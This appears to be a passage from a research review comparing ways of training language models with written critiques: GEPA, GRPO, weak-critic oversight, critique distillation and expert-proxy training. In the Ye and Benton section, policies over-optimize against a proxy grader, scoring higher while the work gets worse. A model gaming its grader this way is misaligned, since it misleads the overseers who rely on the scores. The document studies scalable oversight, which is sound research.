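Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, using Qwen3 8B. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts per task.

| Task | Unoptimized | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollout budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
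| PUPA (protecting private information) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

The GEPA paper reports that GEPA beat GRPO by 6% on average and by up to 20%, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. These figures are percentage points, and the largest gap, on HotpotQA, is 19. GRPO did better on AIME, but its 6-point lead amounts to fewer than two questions, because the test has only 30 (each asked five times).

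The figure of 35 comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its final prompt after 678 rollouts. The search continued after that, since a later prompt could have been better. Over its whole budget, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. But most of GEPA's rollouts were for validation, while all 24,000 of GRPO's were for training. GEPA needed only 79 to 737 training rollouts to reach its best results. These counts exclude calls to the reflection model that rewrites the prompts.

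GEPA also raised the average score of GPT-4.1 mini, whose weights OpenAI has not released, from 53.0 to 65.2 across the six tasks. The GEPA runs cost $86 in total.

All six tasks had a dependable score, and with an answer key, grading 24,000 attempts takes no more of a supervisor's time than grading 678. GEPA and GRPO also learned from the same training examples, so GEPA saved computation but no labelling. The comparison included no human judge or reward model trained on human preferences, so it doesn't show whether GEPA would take less of a physician's time than RLHF.

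### How strong the baseline was

GRPO training had almost no effect on two of the tasks, with three more correct answers out of 300 on HotpotQA and three fewer out of 294 on IFBench. Agrawal and colleagues used LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added weights, and tried several values of three settings by hand. They accumulated gradients over 20 steps before each update. If these are the same steps as the 500 in the training run, GRPO updated the weights only 25 times. Agrawal and colleagues also note that other researchers who use GRPO typically run up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts, so 24,000 may be too few to show what it can do. As a check, they trained all the weights on one task, a simplified version of HoVer, and found a similar gap.

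A third method in the same experiment, MIPROv2, helps separate the effect of written feedback from that of editing prompts. It searches for good combinations of instructions and worked examples, using scores but no critiques. It raised the HotpotQA score by 13 points, compared with 20 for GEPA and 1 for GRPO. On HoVer, the gains were 12, 17 and 3 points respectively. On these two tasks, a method that edited prompts using only scores achieved most of GEPA's advantage over GRPO. The pattern didn't hold in mathematics, where MIPROv2 lowered both scores and GEPA raised them.

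GEPA's two largest leads over GRPO came on HotpotQA and HoVer, where its feedback listed the documents the system had failed to find. This information came from the answer key, and GRPO received only a score based on it. On PUPA, where the feedback only split the score into two parts, GEPA led by 5 points. This pattern fits the information argument, although six tasks are too few to establish a trend. IFBench is an exception, because the feedback listed every constraint the answer had missed, yet GEPA led by less than 3 points, perhaps because the test used constraint types absent from the training examples.

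Lee and colleagues tested Feedback Descent on four of the six tasks with the same model, and it beat GRPO on all four. It scored 60.0 on both HotpotQA and HoVer, 38.8 on IFBench and 90.9 on PUPA. But they took GRPO's scores from Agrawal and colleagues, so if that baseline was weak, both papers' comparisons with GRPO share the weakness. Compared with GEPA, Feedback Descent did better on HoVer, marginally better on IFBench, and slightly worse on HotpotQA and PUPA.

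Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that such comparisons mix up three possible causes: how informative the feedback is, how efficiently the method searches, and what behaviour a prompt or a weight update can produce. Wahi also cites Chang and Chen (2026), where a simpler prompt search was competitive and GRPO did better on some tasks. *p1* (2026) removes one difference by using reinforcement learning to write prompts while keeping the task model's weights fixed. This did about as well as GEPA on IFBench, and neither method improved much on the original model in competition mathematics.

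*Learning, Fast and Slow*, which Agrawal co-led, has a more thorough reinforcement learning baseline, with a newer algorithm and up to 1,500 training steps. It covers different tasks, so it doesn't settle how well GRPO could have done on the original six. The paper accepts that prompt optimization alone usually can't match the gains from changing the weights. Combining the two methods reached reinforcement learning's best score in 1.4 to 3 times fewer training steps. The combination was also estimated to level off at a higher score than reinforcement learning on all three main tasks: 47.4% against 43.0% for predicting what a program outputs, 49.2% against 46.4% for mathematics, and 25.0% against 17.3% for a harder version of HoVer. In these results written feedback still speeds up learning, but as an addition to reward training and by much less than 35 times.

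### Feedback Descent on molecules

The molecule experiments also compare Feedback Descent with reinforcement learning. For each of six proteins, Lee and colleagues started from three simple molecules and ran the loop for 1,000 steps. The best molecules scored 9.91 on average, compared with 8.90 for REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method for designing molecules. On three of the proteins, Feedback Descent found a molecule that scored higher than any of the 260,155 in a reference database. Stanford AI Lab reports that Feedback Descent needed 3.8 times fewer docking calls than REINVENT on average. Each call runs the binding simulation once, which is usually the most computationally demanding part of the search.

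Feedback Descent had other advantages besides the critiques. Its editor was a general language model with some knowledge of chemistry, and its prompt included facts about the target protein from a biological database. The feedback also compared each candidate with compounds already known to bind to the protein. Much of this information would have been available before anyone tested a candidate, so the experiment doesn't isolate what the model learned from criticism of its own attempts.

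GP-BO, another method that relied on scores, did better than REINVENT, averaging 9.46. It fits a statistical model to the scores of molecules already tested and uses it to choose the next ones. Feedback Descent led GP-BO by 0.45 points, less than half its lead over REINVENT, although GP-BO had the advantage of working directly with the molecules' structure instead of a text description.

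## The view that a weak critic can guide a stronger model

The critics behind GEPA's and Feedback Descent's results could often draw on an answer key or a chemistry simulator, which a layperson supervising a medical model doesn't have. Jin and colleagues argue that such a supervisor can still help if the job is made easier. Labeling training data requires knowing the right answer, and judging requires recognizing it. A critic only has to suggest a direction for revision that doesn't mislead the strong model, which can then use its own knowledge to make the revision.

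Suppose a layperson reads a model's advice on treating a rash and points out that it doesn't mention the patient's other medicines. She doesn't know which of them could cause trouble, but the model may know and have failed to consider it. Jin and colleagues call this way of guiding a stronger model with a weaker critic *weak-critic strong oversight*.

### Sixty-four possible fixes

A simple example shows why a hint can help even if it is often wrong. A program has one bug and 64 possible fixes, only one of which works. An editor with no hint tries the fixes in random order, testing each one. The working fix is equally likely to be in any position, so finding it takes (1 + 64) / 2 = 32.5 tries on average.

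A weak critic guesses which part of the program contains the bug, though it can't name the fix. This hint picks out 8 of the 64 possible fixes, and the editor tries those first. If the hint is right, the search takes an average of (1 + 8) / 2 = 4.5 tries. If it is wrong, the editor tries all 8 and then searches the other 56, for an average of 8 + (1 + 56) / 2 = 36.5 tries. Searching without a hint takes an average of (1 + 64) / 2 = 32.5 tries, so a right hint saves 28 tries and a wrong one adds 4.

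If the critic is right with probability p, the average is 4.5p + 36.5(1 − p), which is below 32.5 whenever p is above 12.5%. A critic who picked one of the eight groups at random would be right 12.5% of the time, so any critic who does better than chance helps.

So far the test has been perfect. Now suppose it always accepts the working fix but also accepts each wrong one 5% of the time, and the editor stops at the first fix that passes. If the working fix is in position k, the editor reaches it only if the test rejects all k − 1 fixes before it, which has a probability of 0.95^(k−1). Averaging over the possible positions gives the chance of ending up with the working fix:

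| | Average tries with a perfect test | Chance of success if the test passes 5% of wrong fixes | Chance of success if it passes 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 32.5 | 30% | 8% |
| Right hint | 4.5 | 84% | 52% |
| Wrong hint | 36.5 | 22% | 1.5% |

The critic still helps whenever its accuracy is above 12.5%. But with the worse test, the editor ends up with a broken program almost half the time even when the hint is right. The example therefore supports relying on a weak critic only when something more reliable decides which revision to keep.

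The 12.5% threshold also assumes that the editor searches blindly, which a strong model seldom does. If the model would choose the right group on its own half the time, a hint that overrides its choice has to be right more than half the time to be worth following. A less accurate hint could still help if the model weighs it against its own judgement and can tell when to ignore it.

### Weak critiques without training

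In the first experiments by Jin and colleagues, the strong model answers a question, the weak model writes a critique, and the strong model revises its answer. Neither model's weights change.

With 16 attempts per question, the critiques raised the strong model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, from 83.84% to 90.40%, or 13 more questions. The gain was larger on IFEval, whose 541 prompts contain requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. The score there rose from 77.82% to 90.76%, or 70 more prompts. On 60 competition problems from AIME, with one attempt at each, the score rose from 71.67% to 75.00%, a difference of two problems that could easily be luck.

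Jin and colleagues conclude that the improvement depends on the quality of the critique, which they test with a "worst critique" condition. On GPQA, the worst critiques removed the whole gain, leaving the score at 83.33%, one question below the model's unaided result. On IFEval, the model still scored 87.99% with the worst critiques, keeping about four fifths of the gain (55 of 70 prompts).

Much of the IFEval gain may therefore come from the second try. A model that rereads "use fewer than 100 words" and counts the words in its answer can fix the problem regardless of the critique. Alternatively, even the worst IFEval critiques may have been fairly good, since the mistakes are easy to spot. The GPQA result is ambiguous too, because a helpful second try and a misleading critique could cancel each other out.

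Some missing controls would help settle this. Jin and colleagues didn't have the strong model revise its answers without a critique, which would show how much a second try helps on its own. They also didn't have it criticize its own answers, so the weak model may have contributed nothing that the strong one couldn't have worked out. Finally, they didn't match the amount of computation. If each attempt consists of an answer and a revision, the strong model writes 32 texts in 16 attempts, so the fair comparison would be with 32 unaided answers.

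### How small a critic can be

Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, come closest to supplying the first control. They used Qwen3 models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters to generate, criticize and revise answers on five tasks, changing the size of one model at a time. With a 32B editor, a 0.6B critic did better than no critic. Averaged over generator sizes, the gain was 4.6 to 9.7 percentage points on the four tasks with percentage scores.

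In one example, a plan for a day of meetings gave Ronald 60 minutes instead of the required 75 and scheduled Nancy partly outside her free hours. The 0.6B critic identified only the first mistake, while the 32B critic identified both. Even so, using a larger critic made little difference overall. On the meeting task, the best and worst critic sizes were 9 points apart, compared with 32 points for the best and worst editor sizes. When the editor was too small, the revision could be worse than the original answer.

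The editor also limits what a strong critic can achieve. In *Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6-Sol watched other models work on programming tasks and wrote notes about their mistakes. The notes raised Qwen3.5-9B's completion rate by 12 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on another. On DeepSWE, a third benchmark made up of long engineering tasks, Qwen3.5-9B completed none with or without the notes. This fits Jin and colleagues' view that a critique helps a model use knowledge it already has.

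Weak critics do worse in some other settings. *Prompt Codebooks* (2026) describes a way of optimizing prompts in which a critic evaluates each component. It reports that replacing an 8B critic with a 3B one lowered the average score by 9.5 points across the six benchmarks that Agrawal and colleagues used for GEPA. A prompt affects every later answer, so a critic's mistakes may do more damage in prompt optimization than in the revision of a single answer.

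### Training the critic

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, tested a 32B critic on programs by GPT-4o, a stronger model. On difficult competition problems, 3.5% of all programs went from wrong to right after revision and 3.9% went from right to wrong, so GPT-4o would have done slightly better without the critic's advice.

They then trained the critic, first on sample critiques informed by test results and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded it when the revised program passed its tests. A Qwen model revised the programs during training, but the critic also helped GPT-4o. The trained critic's feedback fixed 5.0% of GPT-4o's programs and broke 2.6%. After five rounds of criticism and revision, 25.5% of its programs were correct, compared with 20.6% without a critic.

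Training a critic for a model whose weights stay fixed goes back at least to *RL4F* (2023), which did it for GPT-3. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained small open models to advise larger ones. On a set of tax calculations, the larger model made a first attempt, the advisor commented on it, and the larger model revised it. *Critique-RL* (2025) used a 7B model to critique a 72B model's answers in mathematics and science. In the table, the *Critique-RL* figures from before reinforcement learning come from a critic already trained on sample critiques, while those for the other two papers come from models with no training as critics.

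| Source | Task | Editor | Editor alone | With the critic before reinforcement learning | With the critic afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Competition programming | GPT-4o | 20.6 | 20.2 | 23.0 |
| Asawa and colleagues | Tax calculations | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8 | 52.0 | 76.8 |
| *Critique-RL* | MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-72B | 79.1 | 79.2 | 80.3 |
| *Critique-RL* | TheoremQA | Qwen2.5-72B | 21.4 | 21.6 | 23.5 |

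Before reinforcement learning, these critics added almost nothing or did harm. This fits the bug example, since a capable editor's own guesses are often better than the critic's. But on LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, Xie and colleagues' untrained critic raised GPT-4o's score from 32.3% to 35.4%, while the trained one raised it only to 33.4%. Xie and colleagues also state that critics less capable than the model they criticize typically make its performance worse, but their comparison of model sizes hardly supports this. Of the three pairings with a smaller critic, one lowered the score, one left it unchanged and one raised it by a relative 30%.

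Xie and colleagues also tested self-critique, which Jin and colleagues did not. Averaged over three programming benchmarks, GPT-4o scored 43.5% alone, 44.4% after criticizing itself and 44.8% with the trained weak critic. Self-critique therefore achieved most of the gain from one round without a second model, although the weak critic's advantage grew to 1.7 points after five rounds.

*Critique-RL* compared generating, critiquing and revising one answer with taking a majority vote over three independent answers, with the same amount of computation for each. With 7B models as both critic and editor, the revised answers were right 58.4% of the time on MATH, while a model trained directly to solve the problems reached 52.4% with three votes. This shows that criticism can be a better use of computation than more attempts, but the critic was no weaker than the editor.

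The way these critics were trained weakens the argument for using them as supervisors. Xie and colleagues needed program tests to reward their critic, Asawa and colleagues needed the correct tax amounts, and *Critique-RL* needed answer keys. A supervisor who had these could also use them to train the strong model directly, if its weights were available. The trained critics do also help editors stronger than the ones they were trained with. Asawa and colleagues' advisor, trained only with GPT-4.1 mini, raised GPT-5.2 from 67.2% to 85.6% on the same kind of tax problem. But an overseer without an answer key would need a critic trained on tasks that somebody can score to remain useful on tasks that nobody can.

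### Guiding without judging

If a critic can guide a model without being able to judge its work, the two skills should be separable in experiments, and to some extent they are. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained a 14B model on about 10,000 sample critiques. On AIME 2025, its accuracy in telling right answers from wrong ones rose from 52% to 81%, but answers revised using its critiques were right only 15.0% of the time, up from 14.5% before this training. The critiques often located the mistake but gave only vague advice on correcting it. When Tang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the critic for successful revisions as well as correct judgements, the revised answers were right 21.2% of the time.

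In *Critique-RL*, critiques from a 7B model raised a 72B model's score on TheoremQA by two points, even though the 7B critic correctly judged whether the larger model's answer was right only 47% of the time. A critic that called every answer wrong would have been correct about 79% of the time.

A critic's ability to judge answers does help, though. When *Critique-RL* stopped rewarding correct judgements in the second stage of training, the accuracy of a 3B model's revised answers on MATH fell from 48.6% to 47.3%. A critic that can't recognize a correct answer may ask for changes to it, as happened with Self-Refine. *Opera* tries to limit this damage by letting the critic stay silent and by checking its notes against the evidence before delivering them.

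A weak critic can sometimes be useful to a stronger model. Tang and colleagues' critic also examined answers from QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model, and discarded those it marked as wrong before a majority vote over the rest. With 32 answers per problem, this scored 1.5 points higher on AIME 2025 than an ordinary majority vote and 1.1 points higher than having QwQ filter its own answers.

### On-policy critique distillation

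To carry the benefit over to new answers, Jin and colleagues train the strong model to behave as if it had received the critique, a method they call *on-policy critique distillation* (OPCD). Each round has five steps:

1. The strong model answers every training question eight times.
2. The weak model criticizes each answer.
3. The strong model revises each answer using the critique.
4. A filter keeps the critiques that led to a correct revision and that also pass a check for relevance and usefulness.
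5. Training changes the strong model's weights so that its predictions without the critique move closer to its predictions with it.

*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to match the predictions of another, the teacher. Here both are the same model, but only the teacher sees the critique. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model can sometimes judge how a text should continue better than it can write the continuation unaided. In on-policy distillation, the training texts are the model's own answers.

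For a question x, an answer y and a critique f, the loss is

Σₜ KL( π(·|x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(·|x, f, y₍<t₎) )

averaged over all the critiques that pass the filter. Here y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before word piece t, and the KL divergence compares the student's probabilities for the next piece with the teacher's. The training step treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed.

Suppose the student gives two possible next words in an answer probabilities of 90% and 10%. The teacher, whose prompt includes the critique that the answer overlooks a drug interaction, gives them 50% each. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The divergence is zero where the critique doesn't change the prediction, so the student should change most where the criticism applies. The revised answer doesn't appear in the loss, because OPCD uses it only to decide whether to keep the critique.

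That decision requires knowing whether the revised answer is correct. For GPQA, this takes an answer key, which a supervisor who knows less than the model doesn't have. OPCD therefore lets the critic know less, but training still needs a reliable judge, and replacing the answer key is a separate problem.

Even with the answer key, a correct revision is weak evidence that the critique was good. GPQA questions have four options, so a random guess is right a quarter of the time, and the filter doesn't require the first answer to have been wrong. Jin and colleagues therefore added the check for relevance and usefulness. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a stricter rule that rewards a critique only if it identifies a real weakness, the editor acts on it, and the revision improves on that particular weakness.

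### Gains and a late decline

For instruction following, Jin and colleagues used Phi-4-14B as the strong model and the smaller Phi-4-mini as the critic. They first fine-tuned the critic on 2,500 examples. Before training, the strong model answered 61.6% of IFEval prompts correctly, averaged over eight answers to each. Its score peaked at 68.7% during training and was almost as high at the end.

For science questions, Jin and colleagues used a 1.7B Qwen3 model to critique a 4B one. They trained on 129 GPQA questions from outside the Diamond set and tested on another 121. The average score rose from 38.22% (370 of 968 answers correct) to 42.67% (413) after six rounds, then fell to 39.26% (380) after ten. The peak is biased upward because it is the best of ten results on the same test questions. A developer would need a separate set of questions to decide when to stop training.

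The share of questions with at least one correct answer out of eight rose from 70.2% at the start to its highest value, 76.9%, in the last round, although the average had lost most of its gain by then. The final model could therefore solve more of the questions at least occasionally, but someone would have to pick out its correct answers.

Jin and colleagues suggest that science questions give a noisier training signal, because a weak critique may point in a useful direction but be too imprecise to help with every answer. The loss also rose throughout the science training, from 4.1 to 16.1, so the predictions with and without the critique were moving apart.

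The choice of teacher may have contributed, since in OPCD the teacher changes whenever the student does. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that a changing teacher can create a feedback loop. Training makes the model more confident, that model becomes the next teacher, and its answers become shorter and less accurate. Keeping the teacher fixed at the starting weights worked better.

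A similar decline appears even when the teacher has no relevant information. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026), the teacher saw a worked solution to a different mathematics problem from the one it was evaluating. A 1.7B model trained this way still improved from 49.9% to 55.4% on AIME 2024 after 100 updates, then fell to 51.4% after 400. As in Jin and colleagues' experiment, the share of problems solved at least once went up while the average went down. The early gain was about as large as OPCD's in science, although the models and tests differed. Without a run using critiques of unrelated questions, it is hard to know how much of OPCD's gain came from what the weak critic wrote.

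Jin and colleagues also didn't compare OPCD with other ways of using the same answer key, such as GRPO or showing the teacher the correct solution. Kara and Ersoy (2026) made both comparisons for a similar method in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*. Training with critiques that followed the model's reasoning step by step beat GRPO by 16 points and beat training with reference solutions by 5. They explain that a reference solution is worded differently from the student's own throughout, so it pushes the student to change even the steps it got right, while a critique mainly affects the steps that failed.

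It is less clear how much of this advantage a weak critic can provide. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai et al., 2026) measures how strongly a critique changes the teacher's predictions just after a mistake, relative to their normal variation elsewhere in the answer. To isolate the effect of the critique's content, it subtracts the effect of a critique from a different problem. On answers by a 1.7B Qwen3 model, GPT-5.2's critiques shifted the predictions by 0.75 to 0.99 standard deviations, depending on the task, while the 1.7B model's critiques of its own answers shifted them by 0.16 to 0.25. GPT-5.2 located a real mistake to within five sentences in about 60% of the wrong answers, compared with about 20% for the small model. Both critics had the reference solution, so a weak critic without one would probably find even fewer mistakes.

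## The view that feedback has to reach the weights

Jin and colleagues use on-policy critique distillation to train the effect of a critique into the strong model's weights, and other researchers consider a step like this essential. These researchers agree that a critique contains more information than a reward, but they object to leaving it in a prompt or a file of past comments. Rewriting prompts brought little improvement in several of their experiments. A model that improves only after criticism is also of limited use to people who want a good answer the first time.

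Ye and Benton (2026) test this view most directly in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They study tasks with no answer key, where an expert can judge work well but doesn't have time to judge much of it.

### Training a stand-in for the expert

In one setting, Qwen3-8B wrote stories of about 1,000 words on suggested topics. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment, in enough detail that someone could carry it out in about a week. The proposals were real ones from two research training programmes.

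A more capable model played the expert: Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. It wrote a detailed critique of each output, then gave a score out of 100. Because an expert can't grade every training attempt, a cheaper grader supplied the proxy reward. This grader, the proxy, started as a copy of the model in training. The method then repeats four steps:

1. Train the policy by reinforcement learning against the proxy's scores.
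2. At intervals, have the expert judge a sample of new outputs, and stop when the expert's scores start to fall.
3. Collect the expert's critiques of what the policy now writes.
4. Use the critiques to update the proxy, then resume training.

Step 2 is to check for *over-optimization*, where the proxy's scores keep rising while the quality of the work falls. Ye and Benton found it difficult to reverse, so they checked for it every 50 training steps when the proxy was easy to exploit.

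Ye and Benton tried two main ways of updating the proxy. The first method changed only its prompt. The expert model compared its own grading of ten outputs with the proxy's and wrote a rubric to bring the two closer. Ye and Benton generated 10 or 20 rubrics this way and combined the three that produced the closest agreement with the expert. The second method fine-tuned the proxy's weights to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores. Fine-tuned proxies held up better, so Ye and Benton updated them on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for a decline.

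They also trained each policy directly on the expert's scores to find the best achievable result. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows how much of that gain each of the other methods recovered, and how many fewer expert judgements it needed than direct training.

| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize the policy's prompt, leave its weights alone | 0% | 25% |
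| Train against a proxy that has seen no expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Train against a proxy with critiques in its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Train against a proxy fine-tuned on critiques | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The prompt optimizer was a method like GEPA, which had done best with a Qwen3 model of the same size when the feedback listed missing documents. A prompt can state that kind of lesson as a rule, but it may be harder to write instructions for better prose. The comparison isn't entirely even, though, because Ye and Benton gave the prompt optimizer hundreds to thousands of expert judgements, while the fine-tuned proxies for stories started from at least 3,000 and received more at every update.

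The research plans also show that putting critiques in the proxy's prompt doesn't always help. Haiku recovered 39% of the gain with expert feedback used only to decide when to stop, so the rubrics added nothing. Ye and Benton suggest that a more capable grader may need less explicit guidance. Fine-tuning on the critiques still recovered the full gain.

### Critiques or scores

The expert supplied both a critique and a score, so Ye and Benton tested whether the critiques were necessary by training another proxy for the stories on the scores alone. It used as many expert judgements as their largest fine-tuning run. Each update brought this proxy back into agreement with the expert, but the policy over-optimized against it within 200 steps every time. Proxies trained on the critiques were much more robust, even with a fraction of the data.

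This is good evidence that written feedback can matter most in a method that changes weights. But the proxy trained on critiques also wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, whereas the other used an extra layer to produce a number directly. Writing before scoring may make a grader harder to fool, even without training on critiques. A proxy that reasoned in its own words but learned only from the expert's scores would help separate the two explanations.

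In the opposite experiment, critiques without scores worked just as well as both together. Ye and Benton showed the proxy an expert's critique of a story and had it grade the story. They discarded any grading that mentioned the critique, then trained the proxy to produce the remaining gradings without seeing the critique. With their smallest data budget, this recovered about 80% of the gain. So a human expert could contribute only comments, which may be easier than keeping a 100-point scale consistent over thousands of stories. Even Opus 4.1's grades varied by 4 to 5 points when it graded the same story repeatedly.

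Ye and Benton also looked for a way to tell in advance whether a proxy was good enough. For a small training step, they estimate

change in expert score ≈ η · E[R_exp · A_pr]

Here R_exp is the expert's score for an output, A_pr is how far the proxy scores that output above or below the average for the same prompt, and η reflects the size of the step. Suppose the expert gives four stories 40, 50, 60 and 70, and the proxy scores them 3 below average, 1 above, 1 below and 3 above. The average product is (−120 + 50 − 60 + 210) / 4 = 20. It is positive, so training should raise the expert's score even though the proxy ranks the middle two stories in the wrong order.

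The estimate was too optimistic and usually predicted improvement even while the expert's scores were falling, perhaps because incoherent or overlong outputs can make quality collapse suddenly. Comparing proxies this way still helped choose between similar ones, but it couldn't replace the expert's checks during training.

### An expert who is short of time

The experiment concerns scarce supervision. Opus was more capable than the models it supervised, and Ye and Benton chose this design to represent people who are able to judge the outputs but have too many to judge them all. With a less capable supervisor, the same loop would teach the proxy the supervisor's mistakes and then train the policy to conform to them.

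Even a method that greatly reduces the need for expert feedback can still require more than one expert can supply. The prompted proxies for stories used about 3,000 expert judgements, which Ye and Benton describe as 50 times fewer than direct training. Direct training therefore needed about 150,000, and a method that needs 20 times fewer would still need 7,500. A physician doing ten reviews a week would take more than 14 years to supply them. A panel of paid experts could do it, and the method would take much less of their time than direct training.

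The same expert model, Opus, also measured success, so a method recovers 100% when Opus scores its outputs as highly as those of a policy trained directly on Opus's scores. Nobody checked whether human readers preferred the stories or whether the research plans led to better experiments. The study covers two tasks, and Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. They report that results differed more between methods than between repeated runs, but repeated runs still varied considerably.

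### Asking for an answer that would earn praise

In Ye and Benton's loop, the proxy learns from the text of a critique, but the policy receives only a number. Other methods give the policy the text itself. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) orders training methods by how much of the feedback they preserve, from complete critiques down to a single scalar.

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the *feedback-conditional policy*, which, of the methods that train on feedback, preserves the most of it. A critic comments on a model's answers, and the model learns to produce each answer when given the question and the critic's comment on that answer. It thus learns which kinds of answer receive comments such as "incoherent and incomplete" or "accurate and clear". After training, a user puts a favourable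 comment in front of a new question, and the model writes an answer that fits the comment.

For a question x, an answer o and a comment c, the ideal result of this training is

π(o | x, c) ∝ π_ref(o | x) · p(c | x, o)

The first factor is how likely the original model was to give the answer, and the second is how likely the critic is to make that comment about it. Suppose the original model answers correctly 30% of the time, and the critic praises 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Asking for a praised answer then gives a correct one with probability 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or 79%. If the critic praised correct and wrong answers equally often, that probability would stay at 30%.

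Luo and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen model on mathematics, with GPT-5-nano as the critic. Learning from a fixed set of comments raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 27.0% to only 28.8%. They then repeatedly had the model answer questions with a favourable comment in the prompt, collected new comments on its answers, and trained it on those. Accuracy reached 38.7%, which matched but didn't clearly beat the 38.4% from GRPO using GPT-5-nano's scores. Nearly all the gain from written feedback came from fresh comments on the model's latest answers.

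The method also depended on numbers more than the paper's title suggests. Luo and colleagues chose one correct and one incorrect answer per question for the initial training, which requires knowing the right answer. They also used GPT-5-nano's scores to select the favourable comments.

The trained model closely followed the comment in its prompt. On MATH500, accuracy was 68.5% with a favourable comment and 17.1% with a harsh one. This gives users some control, but praise for the wrong quality can mislead the model. When the favourable comments included praise for conciseness, answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* warns that models trained on whole critiques may learn to follow even incorrect ones. That would be a serious flaw if the supervisor knew less than the model.

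An earlier paper, *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala et al., 2024), also had a model generate text conditioned on the desired feedback. On summarization, its method matched PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm, with 20% of the samples.

### Learning to do without the critic

A model can also learn from the revision that follows a critique. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, let a model attempt a problem, read a critique and try again. Ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts mostly taught the model to use the critique, and on most tasks it improved the first attempt little more than training without critiques did. They therefore trained the model to give the better second answer from the original question alone.

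This requires a change to GRPO, which normally subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Suppose two of eight first attempts are correct, and after criticism all eight revisions are correct. Subtracting the revisions' average gives each revision a score of 1 − 1 = 0, so the model learns nothing from them. Song and colleagues subtract the average of the first attempts instead. Each revision then scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and training makes the model more likely to give such answers without criticism.

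Song and colleagues also tested a method that trains the model to predict what the critic will write about its answers, as well as training it on the usual reward. Both methods trained Llama-3.1-8B, with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model as the critic. The table shows results for first attempts, made without the critic. Their own version of Feedback Descent represents methods that optimize only text.

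| Task | Before training | GRPO | Feedback Descent | Training on revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 5.5% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 41.5% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Stories (LitBench, scored 1–10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.25 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| Varied writing (WritingBench, scored 1–10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 5.30 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

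No prompt that Feedback Descent found made the model better at the logic puzzles, while training on text feedback more than doubled GRPO's score. Another puzzle, finding the shortest path through a grid, suggests why critiques helped. Under GRPO alone, the model settled into answering "infeasible" for every grid. A critic could point to a legal move that the model had ruled out, and training could then reinforce the successful revised answer.

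The results on stories complicate the case for changing weights. Feedback Descent improved stories far more than GRPO did and came close to both of Song and colleagues' methods, whereas Ye and Benton's prompt optimizer gained nothing on a similar task. The models and judges differed, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. The improvement from prompting also didn't carry over to the broader set of writing tasks, where Feedback Descent scored below the untrained model and the weight-based methods scored above it.

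Song and colleagues ran Feedback Descent for only five rounds, with at most 200 training examples, although they found that more examples didn't help. Weight training did better in this comparison, but a longer search over prompts might have narrowed the gap.

### Critiques for problems the model always fails

Critiques can also help with the failures that stall GRPO. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* that after reinforcement learning, a 7B Qwen model still failed all four attempts on 29% of its training questions. Given step-by-step critiques of those attempts, it solved 55% of those questions.

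The paper's method, Critique-GRPO, uses such successes in training. If every attempt at a question fails, a critic comments on each one and the policy revises them. The method adds some of the revisions, correct ones first, to the group of original attempts and trains the policy on both. It gives extra weight to words in the revisions that the policy would have been unlikely to write, because the policy has most to learn from these.

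Across eight reasoning benchmarks, Critique-GRPO averaged 47.1% with the 7B model, compared with 42.7% for the best version of GRPO. With Qwen3-8B, the scores were 68.3% and 64.5%. The critic's size made little difference. A 7B model trained as a critic did slightly better than GPT-4o or a 405B Llama model.

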